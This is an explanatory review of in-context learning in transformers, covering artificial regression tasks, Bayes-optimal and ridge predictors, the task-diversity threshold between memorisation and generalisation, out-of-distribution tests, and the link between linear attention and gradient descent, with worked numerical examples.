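# In-context learning in transformers, studied through artificial tasks and solvable models

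## In-context learning and tasks with a known best answer

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Wide interest in it began with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Some researchers study this ability in language models trained on very large collections of text, while others train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, such as fitting a straight line to a few points, where a formula gives the best possible prediction. With artificial tasks, researchers can make exact statements about small networks and, in some simplified cases, derive a full mathematical solution. How far those statements hold for language models is partly an open question.

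### Two meanings of the term

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with a translation exercise. Given the input "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", called the prompt or context, a language model continues with "dog", although nobody has adjusted its weights for this exercise. Brown and colleagues call the setting few-shot when the prompt has several worked examples (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), one-shot when it has one, and zero-shot when it has only an instruction.

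In-weights learning, the opposite of in-context learning, means answering from what training stored in the weights, without using the examples in the input. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) distinguishes learning through parameter updates from learning from context without gradients. The two are harder to distinguish by behaviour, as the translation example shows. The model could hardly have produced "dog" without having seen both words in training, and the French–English pairs in the prompt may only have indicated which of many stored skills to apply. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns it saw in training, and Garg and colleagues start from the same question.

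One formal definition of in-context learning covers the narrower of its two common meanings, learning a task from input–output pairs. It assumes a family of functions, a probability distribution over that family and another over inputs. Each prompt uses one function f and several inputs, all drawn at random from these distributions. The prompt lists x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), followed by a new input, the query. A model learns the family in context, up to an error ε, if its average error on the query is at most ε. The definition concerns only what the model does with a prompt, so it also applies to methods that are not neural networks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares is an in-context learner for linear functions, because it takes in a small dataset and returns a prediction for a new point.

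In the broader sense, in-context learning is any fall in prediction error later in a sequence. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measure it as the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it.) If the loss were 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score would be −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but say that other choices do not change their conclusions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) take a still broader view in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, arguing that any sequences in which the context helps prediction in a non-trivial way will give rise to some in-context learning. They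 include even a network repeating an item it saw a few steps earlier, as well as working out what a pronoun refers to.

Computing the score does not require choosing a task, so it is convenient for comparing whole language models. But it combines everything that makes later text easier to predict, from the topic to the names of the characters, and Olsson and colleagues concede that it does not isolate particular behaviours. A network could score well and still be bad at learning a function from pairs. The regression experiments in this literature use the narrow meaning of in-context learning, so their results may not extend to the broad one.

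### Attention and next-token training

The networks studied here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They work on a sequence of tokens, which in an artificial regression task can be plain vectors of numbers. The network converts each token to an internal vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer applies attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

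Attention uses three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j that it can draw on, and divides by the square root of the key dimension d. It then exponentiates these numbers and rescales them so that they sum to one, an operation called the softmax. The output is the average of the values vⱼ under the resulting weights:

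outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

One such set of matrices makes up an attention head, and a layer usually has several heads. In models that predict text from left to right, a mask blocks later positions, so each prediction depends only on what came before.

The exponentials and the rescaling make exact analysis difficult, so theorists often study linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. Suppose the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 0.8 and 2.2. The dot products are 3 and 6. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.047 and 0.953, and the output is 2.13. Linear attention gives 3 × 0.8 + 6 × 2.2 = 15.6. The softmax output always stays between 0.8 and 2.2, whatever the query, while the output of linear attention grows in proportion to the query. That proportionality is useful for fitting a line through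 the origin, although the output still needs rescaling.

In Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, the prompt becomes a matrix Z. Each of the first ℓ columns holds one example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last column holds the query input with a 0 in place of the missing answer. The layer computes

A = Z + (1/ℓ) V Z (KZ)ᵀ (QZ)

where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and the prediction is the entry of A that replaces the 0. This version keeps the pairwise products between tokens. It omits the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers of a full transformer.

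A language model is trained to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the loss. The objective contains no separate term for in-context learning. The ability develops because earlier parts of a sequence carry information about later parts, and a network that uses this information has a lower loss. One known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

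### Why natural text makes a poor laboratory

Determining whether a language model has learned a task from its prompt requires knowing which tasks were in its training data. This information is usually unavailable for commercial models because, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, the developers of closed models do not disclose their training data. Even an open corpus does not come with a list of the tasks it contains. For example, a web page with a bilingual menu is a kind of translation exercise, and no one has counted such pages.

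Test items may also have leaked into the training data. Brown and colleagues worried about this because GPT-3 learned partly from a large crawl of the web, where people post test sets. They found little effect on most datasets, and withheld or flagged their results on a few. *Task Contamination* (2023) distinguishes leaked test items from a subtler problem, which is that the pretraining data may contain a task's training examples. An evaluation is then no longer truly few-shot, even if every test item is new. The number of training examples that its researchers could extract from the GPT-3 series rose with each version from davinci to GPT-3.5-turbo, along with performance on the same tasks with no examples in the prompt. The paper presents this as strong evidence that contamination caused the gains. The correlation is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of versions, which tend to differ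 in more than one way, so it cannot settle the cause.

Contamination also affects newer models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that training corpora are now so large that models almost inevitably train on benchmark samples. Across 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models (models before any fine-tuning) that reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Detecting contamination from the outside is unreliable. The usual methods look for suspiciously high likelihoods on text the model may have seen, but according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, these signals can be weak in modern models.

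Even with perfectly clean data, researchers would face a third obstacle, which is that nobody can compute the best possible score without knowing the probability distribution behind the text. If a model translates 80 per cent of some test sentences correctly after ten examples, researchers cannot tell whether it used the prompt almost perfectly or poorly, because they don't know what the best possible predictor would have scored with the same examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the data distribution as the unknown part of a training process that is otherwise open to inspection. Researchers can read every weight and every training sample, but they have not found a simple description of the data.

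### The artificial-task method

Researchers can avoid these obstacles by generating the data themselves. Garg and colleagues set out a procedure that later work has largely kept, and their experiment on linear functions serves as the example here.

1. Choose a distribution of tasks. A task is a linear function f(x) = w·x of 20 input numbers, fixed by its hidden coefficients w, the weight vector. Each coefficient comes from a standard normal distribution.
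2. Generate sequences. For each prompt the program draws a new weight vector and new random inputs, and lists the inputs with their correct outputs.
3. Train a small transformer from scratch to predict every output in the sequence from the pairs before it. Theirs had 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, about 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It trained for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts each, 32 million in all, and saw no natural text.
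4. Freeze the weights, draw new tasks, and compare the network's predictions with those of the best possible predictor.

The best possible predictor in the last step is the Bayes-optimal one, which has the lowest expected error given the true distribution of tasks and data. It starts from a prior, the distribution of tasks before seeing the prompt, which the experimenter has specified here. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the examples in the prompt to give the posterior, the distribution of tasks given those examples. For squared error, the optimal prediction is the average of the tasks' predictions for the query, weighted by the posterior.

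This is a natural standard for a trained network, because the training objective has the same optimum. Write M for the network's prediction, B for the Bayes-optimal one and y for the true answer. Averaged over the distribution that generated the prompts,

E[(M − y)²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[(B − y)²]

No predictor can remove the last term, which comes from noise and the prompt's limited length. Training can shrink only the first term, which reaches zero only when the network's predictions equal the Bayes-optimal ones. Experimenters can therefore measure the gap between a network and the Bayes-optimal predictor and plot it against prompt length, network size or task diversity (the number of distinct tasks in the training data).

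Statisticians have long used a shared prior to connect related problems. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice through hierarchical models of pupils within schools and repeated measurements within patients. No one gives a transformer the prior, so the model has to learn it from millions of samples and then apply it to a new prompt in a single pass.

Even if a network's predictions match those of the textbook formula, the network may not compute them that way, since different procedures can agree on every prompt an experimenter tries. Which predictor is Bayes-optimal also depends on the distribution of tasks. If the training data repeat a short list of weight vectors, the best predictor for those data assumes the answer is on the list (the memorising predictor), and it can differ sharply from the best predictor for fresh tasks. Lu and colleagues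 therefore test their model on both the weight vectors from training and newly drawn ones. Good results on the old vectors and bad results on the new ones are a sign of memorisation.

### Two uses of the word "physics"

Several research programmes in this area have "physics" in their names. The word covers both controlled experiments and theories that use toy mathematical models and reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. The abstract of a talk, "Physics of AI", describes both, and appears on Microsoft Research's page for *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, by Zhang, Backurs and colleagues.

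A controlled experiment varies one factor at a time and keeps the others fixed. LEGO is an artificial task in which a transformer must follow a chain of simple equations. Zhang and colleagues varied factors such as the network's design and the difference in chain length between training and testing. They found that, with some training data, the network learned shortcuts that failed on simple variants of the task. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and co-workers, applies the same approach to grammar, knowledge and reasoning. The abstract of an ICML tutorial, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, gives the aim as finding universal laws that hold for all language models, whereas a benchmark describes one version of one product. In Part 4.1 of the series, Allen-Zhu argues that noise often hides the differences between architectures at a scale universities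 can afford, such as 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and that artificial tasks reveal them. In April 2025 the company laboratory NTT Research set up a Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group under Hidenori Tanaka, with Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana in its core team. Part of its mission, according to NTT Research (2025), is to borrow from experimental physics to create "systematically controllable spaces" in which to watch a system learn step by step.

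A solvable model is a mathematical model simple enough that a theorist can derive its behaviour without running it. The derivation is often possible only when some size goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which still describes real gases. In Lu and colleagues' linear-attention model, the number of input dimensions goes to infinity, the prompt length and the number of distinct training tasks grow in proportion to it, and the number of training sequences grows with the square of the number of dimensions. They derive a formula for the error and check it against simulations of finite size. Lu's co-author Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard belongs to the Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which the Simons Foundation funds and Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs. Florent Krzakala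 and Lenka Zdeborová in Lausanne are also members.

Solvable models simplify the network, often drastically, so their formulas may not hold once softmax and feed-forward layers are restored. Controlled experiments can use a complete transformer, but there the data are open to doubt. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) criticized one of the *Physics of Language Models* studies for drawing large claims about language models and school mathematics from problems he judged extremely unnatural. His objection to the reach of those claims would apply to any similar study that extends its results to language models without a separate test.

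### A best answer worked out by hand

The smallest interesting case has one hidden coefficient, w. Let y = wx + noise, where w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 0.8) and (2, 2.2), and the query is x = 3.

Least squares, which Yao and colleagues trace to Legendre and Gauss, finds the w that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. For a line through the origin, w = Σxy / Σx². Here Σxy = 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 2.2 = 5.2 and Σx² = 1 + 4 = 5, so w = 1.04 and the prediction at x = 3 is 3.12.

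The Bayes-optimal predictor also uses the prior. Multiplying the prior density by the probability of the two examples gives a posterior for w that is again normal, and its mean minimises

(0.8 − w)² + (2.2 − 2w)² + 0.25w²

The last term penalises large coefficients, and its factor is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Least squares with this penalty is called ridge regression. The penalty adds 0.25 to the denominator, so w = 5.2 / 5.25 = 0.990 and the prediction is 2.97. When the inputs are vectors and the prior is standard normal, the solution is w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the inputs, y contains the outputs, and σ² is the noise variance.

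The posterior also gives the size of the unavoidable error. Its variance is 0.25 / 5.25 = 0.048, so the expected squared error at x = 3 is 9 × 0.048 + 0.25, or about 0.68, compared with about 0.70 for least squares. This difference is so small that an experimenter would need many prompts to tell from the error which method a network resembles. Shorter prompts separate the two methods better. After the first example alone, ridge regression predicts 1.92 at x = 3 and least squares predicts 2.40.

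The earlier attention example used the numbers from this prompt. Linear attention produced 15.6, which divided by 5.25 gives 2.97, the ridge prediction. But the divisor 5.25 depends on the inputs in the prompt, while a trained layer has to apply the same scaling to every prompt of that length. A single linear attention layer can therefore match ridge regression only approximately.

In Garg and colleagues' experiment on linear functions, the outputs have no noise. The penalty then shrinks to zero, and the two methods give the same answer as long as least squares picks the smallest weight vector when several fit the examples equally well. So they could use plain least squares as the upper limit on their transformer's performance.

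## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

Garg and colleagues' linear task has 20 coefficients and no noise, so it is easy to work out how well any method can do. Each example fixes the weight vector in one direction. After 10 examples, half of the directions are still undetermined, and after 20, only one weight vector fits. Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so a method that always answers 0 has an expected error of 1. On this scale, the expected error of least squares falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0.5 after 10 and 0 after 20.

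The trained transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length tested. It was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where least squares makes no error. Two cruder methods did far worse than the transformer on the same prompts. One averages the outputs of the earlier inputs nearest to the query, and the other estimates the weight vector as the average of yᵢxᵢ. The transformer must therefore compute something more elaborate than either, and gradient descent on the examples is one candidate.

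In a further test, the examples stayed fixed while only the query moved, along a random direction. The network's predictions followed the correct straight line as long as the query's length stayed near the usual range. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the query also pointed almost exactly along the part of the true weight vector that the examples determine.

The training loss stays flat for a long initial period, which varies from run to run and tends to grow with the number of dimensions, and then drops sharply. Garg and colleagues shortened this period with a curriculum. They began with inputs that had only 5 non-zero coordinates and prompts of 11 pairs, and added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps. This often made training four times faster. With 50 dimensions and no curriculum, the loss did not fall at all within 500,000 steps. At 20 dimensions, training worked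 with or without the curriculum and produced about equally accurate networks. Across models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, the larger ones generally had lower errors and handled more input dimensions better.

### Prompts unlike those in training

A network might match least squares on familiar prompts and fail on others, so Garg and colleagues changed the prompts without changing the trained weights. In one test, every example input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query could have any pattern. The error was 0.062 after 20 examples, about three times the usual error, and 0.004 after 40, about seven times the usual error. Their description of the model as unaffected is therefore too generous, though a method that relied on nearby examples would have done much worse.

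In another test all inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, so 10 examples were enough to determine the answer. The network's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. The network's predictions were also close to 0 when the query was at right angles to every example. In that case 0 is the best prediction, because the prompt contains no information about the answer.

When the outputs in the prompt were noisy, the transformer's error showed double descent, as the error of least squares does. It rose to a peak when the number of examples was close to the number of coefficients, then fell with more examples. Least squares has this peak because its fit there matches the noise exactly. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would have avoided the peak, but the network had trained only on noiseless prompts, so nothing in its training favored learning such a penalty.

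The network performed worse on inputs whose spread differed between directions. When the variance in the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i², it matched least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Rescaling the prompt caused the clearest failure. The errors after 40 examples were as follows.

| Scaling factor | Weight vector scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
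| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The one-coefficient example suggests why the columns might differ. Least squares divides Σxy by Σx². Scaling the weight vector leaves Σx² unchanged, but tripling the inputs multiplies it by nine. A network that had learned a typical value for Σx², instead of computing it from each prompt, would produce the same difference. Garg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that larger networks, though more robust to most changes, showed no clear improvement on rescaled inputs.

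### Sparse functions, neural networks and decision trees

Garg and colleagues then trained new transformers on other kinds of function, again with 20 input numbers. One kind was sparse linear functions, in which only 3 of the 20 coefficients are nonzero. Least squares cannot use this sparsity, but Lasso can, by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The transformer's error was 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso. Lasso has no closed formula and needs many rounds of optimisation, while the transformer produces its answer in a single pass.

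When the functions to be learned were small neural networks with 100 hidden units, the baseline was a network of the same shape, trained on the examples in the prompt with a variant of gradient descent. The transformer and the baseline both reached an error of 0.17 after 100 examples. The same transformer also fit linear functions, with errors of 0.34, 0.05 and 0.01 after 20, 50 and 100 examples. Linear functions are a rare special case of the functions it was trained on, which makes this result less surprising. The hidden units compute max(0, z), and since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), two of them can represent any linear function.

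The transformer outperformed other methods by the widest margin on decision trees of depth 4, which choose one of 16 values by checking the signs of a few inputs. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.80 for a standard greedy tree-building method and 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. When these methods received only the signs of the inputs, which are all the trees depend on, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31. The comparison still favours the transformer, because it was trained on millions of prompts from the exact distribution of trees used in the test, while the other methods had to start from general assumptions. The result shows that the transformer learned a good prior, but not how close it came to the optimum, because nobody computed the Bayes-optimal error for these trees.

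### Memorised tasks

After 40 examples, the network's error was more than 200 times lower than the estimated error from storing all 32 million weight vectors seen in training on linear functions and answering with the nearest one. Garg and colleagues made this estimate by drawing 32 million random vectors, then drawing new ones and measuring the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the collection. The average error would be 0.216, because random points in 20 dimensions lie far apart even when there are millions of them.

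They also trained networks on a fixed list of weight vectors, always with fresh inputs. With a list of 10,000, using the nearest stored vector would give an error of 0.505, but the network performed nearly as well as the one trained on unlimited vectors. Even 1,000 vectors were enough for some in-context learning. These calculations rule out a network that looks up only the nearest stored vector. A network could still favor the vectors it had seen and blend several of them, which can be detected by working out the best possible blend.

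Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made this comparison. Suppose that training used a pool of M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, each equally often. The Bayes-optimal predictor for such data, the memorising predictor, first measures how badly each vector in the pool fits the examples:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²

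It then gives each vector a weight and predicts with the weighted average:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Sₗ/2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance and pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i. The weights have the same softmax form as attention weights. With an empty prompt they are all equal, so the prediction uses the plain average of the pool.

The earlier prompt had the examples (1, 0.8) and (2, 2.2), noise variance 0.25 and query x = 3. If the pool contains only w = 0.5 and w = 1.5, the squared errors on the examples sum to 0.3² + 1.2² = 1.53 for w = 0.5 and 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13 for w = 1.5. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 3.06 and 2.26, so w = 1.5 is exp(3.06 − 2.26) = 2.23 times as probable as w = 0.5 and has posterior weight 2.23/3.23 = 0.69. The weighted average of the coefficients is 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 1.5 = 1.19, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3.57. Ridge regression,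 the generalising predictor for this problem, gives 2.97.

More examples widen the gap between the two predictions. If the prompt repeated these two points a hundred times, ridge regression would estimate w at about 1.04 and predict 3.12. The memorising predictor would put almost all its weight on 1.5, the slightly better of its two options, and predict 4.5. It can be this confident in a wrong value because its prior excludes every value outside the pool.

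### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues used regression tasks with 8 coefficients, up to 16 examples per prompt and noise variance 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and 2 attention heads per layer. For each pool size M, they drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and trained the network on prompts that used only these vectors, with new inputs and noise each time. A standard run of 500,000 steps covered 128 million prompts. They then tested the network on tasks from the pool and on newly drawn ones, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the memorising predictor and of ridge regression.

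With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor, nearly optimal on tasks from the pool and poor on new ones. With larger pools, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression once the pool covers the space densely enough, but this takes a much larger pool. At pool sizes in between, the network did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

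To test whether the network only needed more training to match the memorising predictor, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per training step while keeping the pool fixed. If more training were all it needed, the extra data should bring the network closer to that predictor at every pool size. It did for pools of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, where the network moved away from ridge regression. But from 2¹⁵ tasks on, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, on both new and old tasks. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same result.

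From this they infer that the change would become a true phase transition with unlimited prompts per task. No finite experiment can confirm that, but a smaller, 4-layer network provides some support. Its threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks and stayed there with eight times the data. Below the threshold, this network typically approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. This reversal came later for larger pools, at a time roughly proportional to M to the power 0.47. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, slightly before the threshold, the network no longer moved away within the training time.

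Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain these results. A network that stored each task slightly inaccurately would act as if its prior were concentrated in small regions around the training vectors. Raventós and colleagues computed the best predictor of this kind, choosing the region size that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it when trained on 2¹³ or more tasks. They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, a label that later work disputes.

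The threshold depends on the size of the problem and of the network:

| Network | Coefficients per task | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 4 layers | 8 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| Main, 8 layers | 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| Large, 12 layers | 8 | about 2¹⁴ |
| Large, 12 layers | 16 | about 2¹⁵ |
| Large, 12 layers | 32 | about 2¹⁶ |

Raventós and colleagues found experimentally that doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely, which rises exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the large network stayed near ridge regression at every dimension they tried, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as the dimension rose. Lu and colleagues' linear-attention model allows a mathematical treatment of the same setting.

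Adding layers or widening the internal vectors raised the threshold for the small network, but widening the main network made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold steadily as its strength increased a thousandfold, but the resulting networks matched ridge regression less closely. Because this explicit penalty lowered the threshold, Raventós and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may contain a hidden form of regularisation with the same effect.

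Garg and colleagues' network, trained on a pool of 10,000 tasks, came close to the unrestricted one. But a pool of that size would have been below the threshold for Raventós and colleagues' main network, where further training makes the network worse at new tasks. The two set-ups differ in noise, dimension and network size, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a network that does well on new tasks at one point in training may do worse later.

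### Tasks from two families

Every training run described so far used a single family of functions. Language models are trained on many kinds of task, so a predictor must also infer the kind of task from the prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied this problem with two families, one linear and one non-linear, chosen so that they could calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly. This prediction is an average of the best predictions within each family, weighted by the posterior probability of each family. The memorising predictor has the same structure, but averages over stored tasks instead of families.

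They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on N prompts of p examples each. Every prompt had its own function, so N was also the number of training tasks. On 1,000 new prompts they measured the Bayes gap, the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones. The gap generally shrank as either N or p grew. They also proved an upper bound on it for a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to all examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

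m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network computes, d is the number of values in one example (its inputs and its output), and α describes how smoothly the best prediction changes with the prompt. The first term reflects the limited size of the network. The second depends on the total number of examples, pN, and the third on the number of prompts alone. As far as the bound goes, then, longer prompts cannot fully make up for a shortage of tasks.

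To check the formula against the experiments, Wakayama and Suzuki fitted a + b(pN)^(−β) + c/N to the measured gaps. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation, compared with 3 per cent for a formula with N alone and 2 per cent for one with p alone. The comparison somewhat favoured the joint formula, because they had varied both quantities and that formula has an extra parameter. They claim support for the general form of the dependence, not for particular exponents.

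Wakayama and Suzuki also compared the network's error with that of an oracle, a Bayes-optimal predictor given the correct family in advance, to measure how much the network lost by not knowing the family. A well-trained network followed the ordinary Bayes-optimal curve closely and approached the oracle after about three examples. Their theory explains this speed. If each example tends to count against the wrong families, the error from confusing families falls exponentially with the number of examples. They conclude that tests with very short prompts mainly measure whether a model recognises the kind of task, while longer prompts also measure how well it learns the particular function. With three families and noisier outputs, the network needed more examples to recognise the family, but the pattern was the same.

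### Training on part of the task space

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the pool. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead removed a whole region of tasks from training. Their weight vectors had 10 coefficients and length 1, so each was a point on a sphere. Each training prompt used a new vector from a cap, the part of the sphere within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The team trained 12 networks on caps from 15° to 180° (the entire sphere) and tested each in narrow bands at every distance from the pole, with 50 examples per prompt.

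Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°. The transition stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues reduced the number of layers from 10 to 2 or 3.

By a standard formula for areas on a sphere, a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of the surface in ten dimensions, so training left out only a small part of the task space. In three dimensions the same cap covers just 75 per cent, yet the transition was again near 120°. The share of tasks seen in training therefore cannot determine where the transition occurs. Nobody has yet explained why it occurs at this angle. Raventós and colleagues' threshold, by contrast, rose with dimension.

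The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training cap would fail these tests. Its prior assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap, so with many examples its estimate approaches the closest vector on the cap's edge. For a cap of 120° and a task at 175°, that vector is 55° away from the task, and the expected squared error is 2 − 2 cos 55° = 0.85. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. The trained networks had low errors on such tasks, so they succeeded on new tasks by departing from the optimum for their training data, as in the experiments with limited pools.

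Specialisation also helped when there were few examples. Within their own cap, the specialised networks then beat ordinary least squares, because training had given them the weight vector's approximate direction. The network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares when prompts were long.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both kinds of task diversity at once. They trained 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different sizes, and counted an error below 1% of the largest possible error as success. With too few tasks for the size of the cap, the networks failed on all new tasks. With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded on new tasks only inside that cap. They succeeded across the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a large cap.

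The transition also appeared in other problems, at other angles. When the output was a yes-or-no label, it occurred at about 135°. For small non-linear networks with 12 parameters, it occurred at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the parameters were drawn.

### Where trained networks fail

The networks that covered the whole sphere faced a favourable test, because the tasks missing from training were still linear and the inputs still came from the training distribution. Garg and colleagues had already shown with rescaled prompts how much a change in the inputs can hurt performance. According to Goddard and colleagues, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that transformers fail when the input distribution shifts. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs were too uniform, and when they varied the diversity of those inputs, they saw a transition, though a noisy one. Wakayama and Suzuki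 proved that, under their smoothness assumptions, such a shift can widen the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts, so the guarantee is weak for large shifts.

Transformers also fail on some linear tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and co-workers in which transformers failed when the test weight vectors were at right angles to all those used in training. They attribute this to the lack of similarity between the two sets of tasks, as measured by the dot product. The geometry suggests a more specific difficulty. If the training weight vectors have no component in some directions, the correct output never depends on inputs in those directions, so training rewards a network for ignoring them. Training on even a narrow cap avoids this problem, because its vectors have small components in every direction.

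Changing the type of function is harder still. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and tested it on others. It did poorly, and its errors resembled those from fitting a function from the training family to the examples by gradient descent. When several training functions were available, the model tended to use the one with the lowest error on the test prompt. This agrees with the successes described above, since a network that always fits a linear function will do well on any linear task, wherever the task's weight vector lies on the sphere. It also agrees with Garg and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained on small neural networks also worked on linear functions, which its training family already contained.

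Wang and colleagues extend the argument to language models' well-known ability to learn from a prompt to use abstract labels that they have never seen in that role. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this ability appeared only when the training and test distributions were the same, so they doubt some researchers' view that it is a sign of learning new tasks.

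## Which algorithm the trained network runs

Several procedures lead to the same least-squares weight vector. The textbook formula inverts a matrix, gradient descent improves a guess in many small steps, and Newton's method takes fewer, larger steps. A transformer that predicts as accurately as least squares could be using any of these, or none. To find out which, researchers have written out weights by hand and compared them with trained ones, and have tracked how the prediction forms from layer to layer.

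### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent on the prompt's examples adjusts an estimate w to reduce the loss (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², where N is the number of examples. The estimate exists only in the network's activations. With step size η, each step is

w ← w + (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

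w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that this single gradient step is linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the outputs as values, multiplied by a constant. Up to that constant, the step is also the same as the cruder method of averaging yᵢxᵢ. Garg and colleagues' transformer easily beat that method, so a single step cannot explain their 12-layer network.

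On the two-point prompt (1, 0.8), (2, 2.2), with η = 0.2, each gradient descent step halves the remaining distance between w and its least-squares value, 1.04. With N = 2, the factor η/N is 0.1. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 5.2 and the sum of xᵢ² is 5, so the first step from w = 0 gives w = 0.52. The second adds 0.1 × (5.2 − 5 × 0.52) = 0.26, which makes 0.78. At x = 3, the prediction after one step is 1.56, a tenth of the 15.6 that raw linear attention produced from the same numbers.

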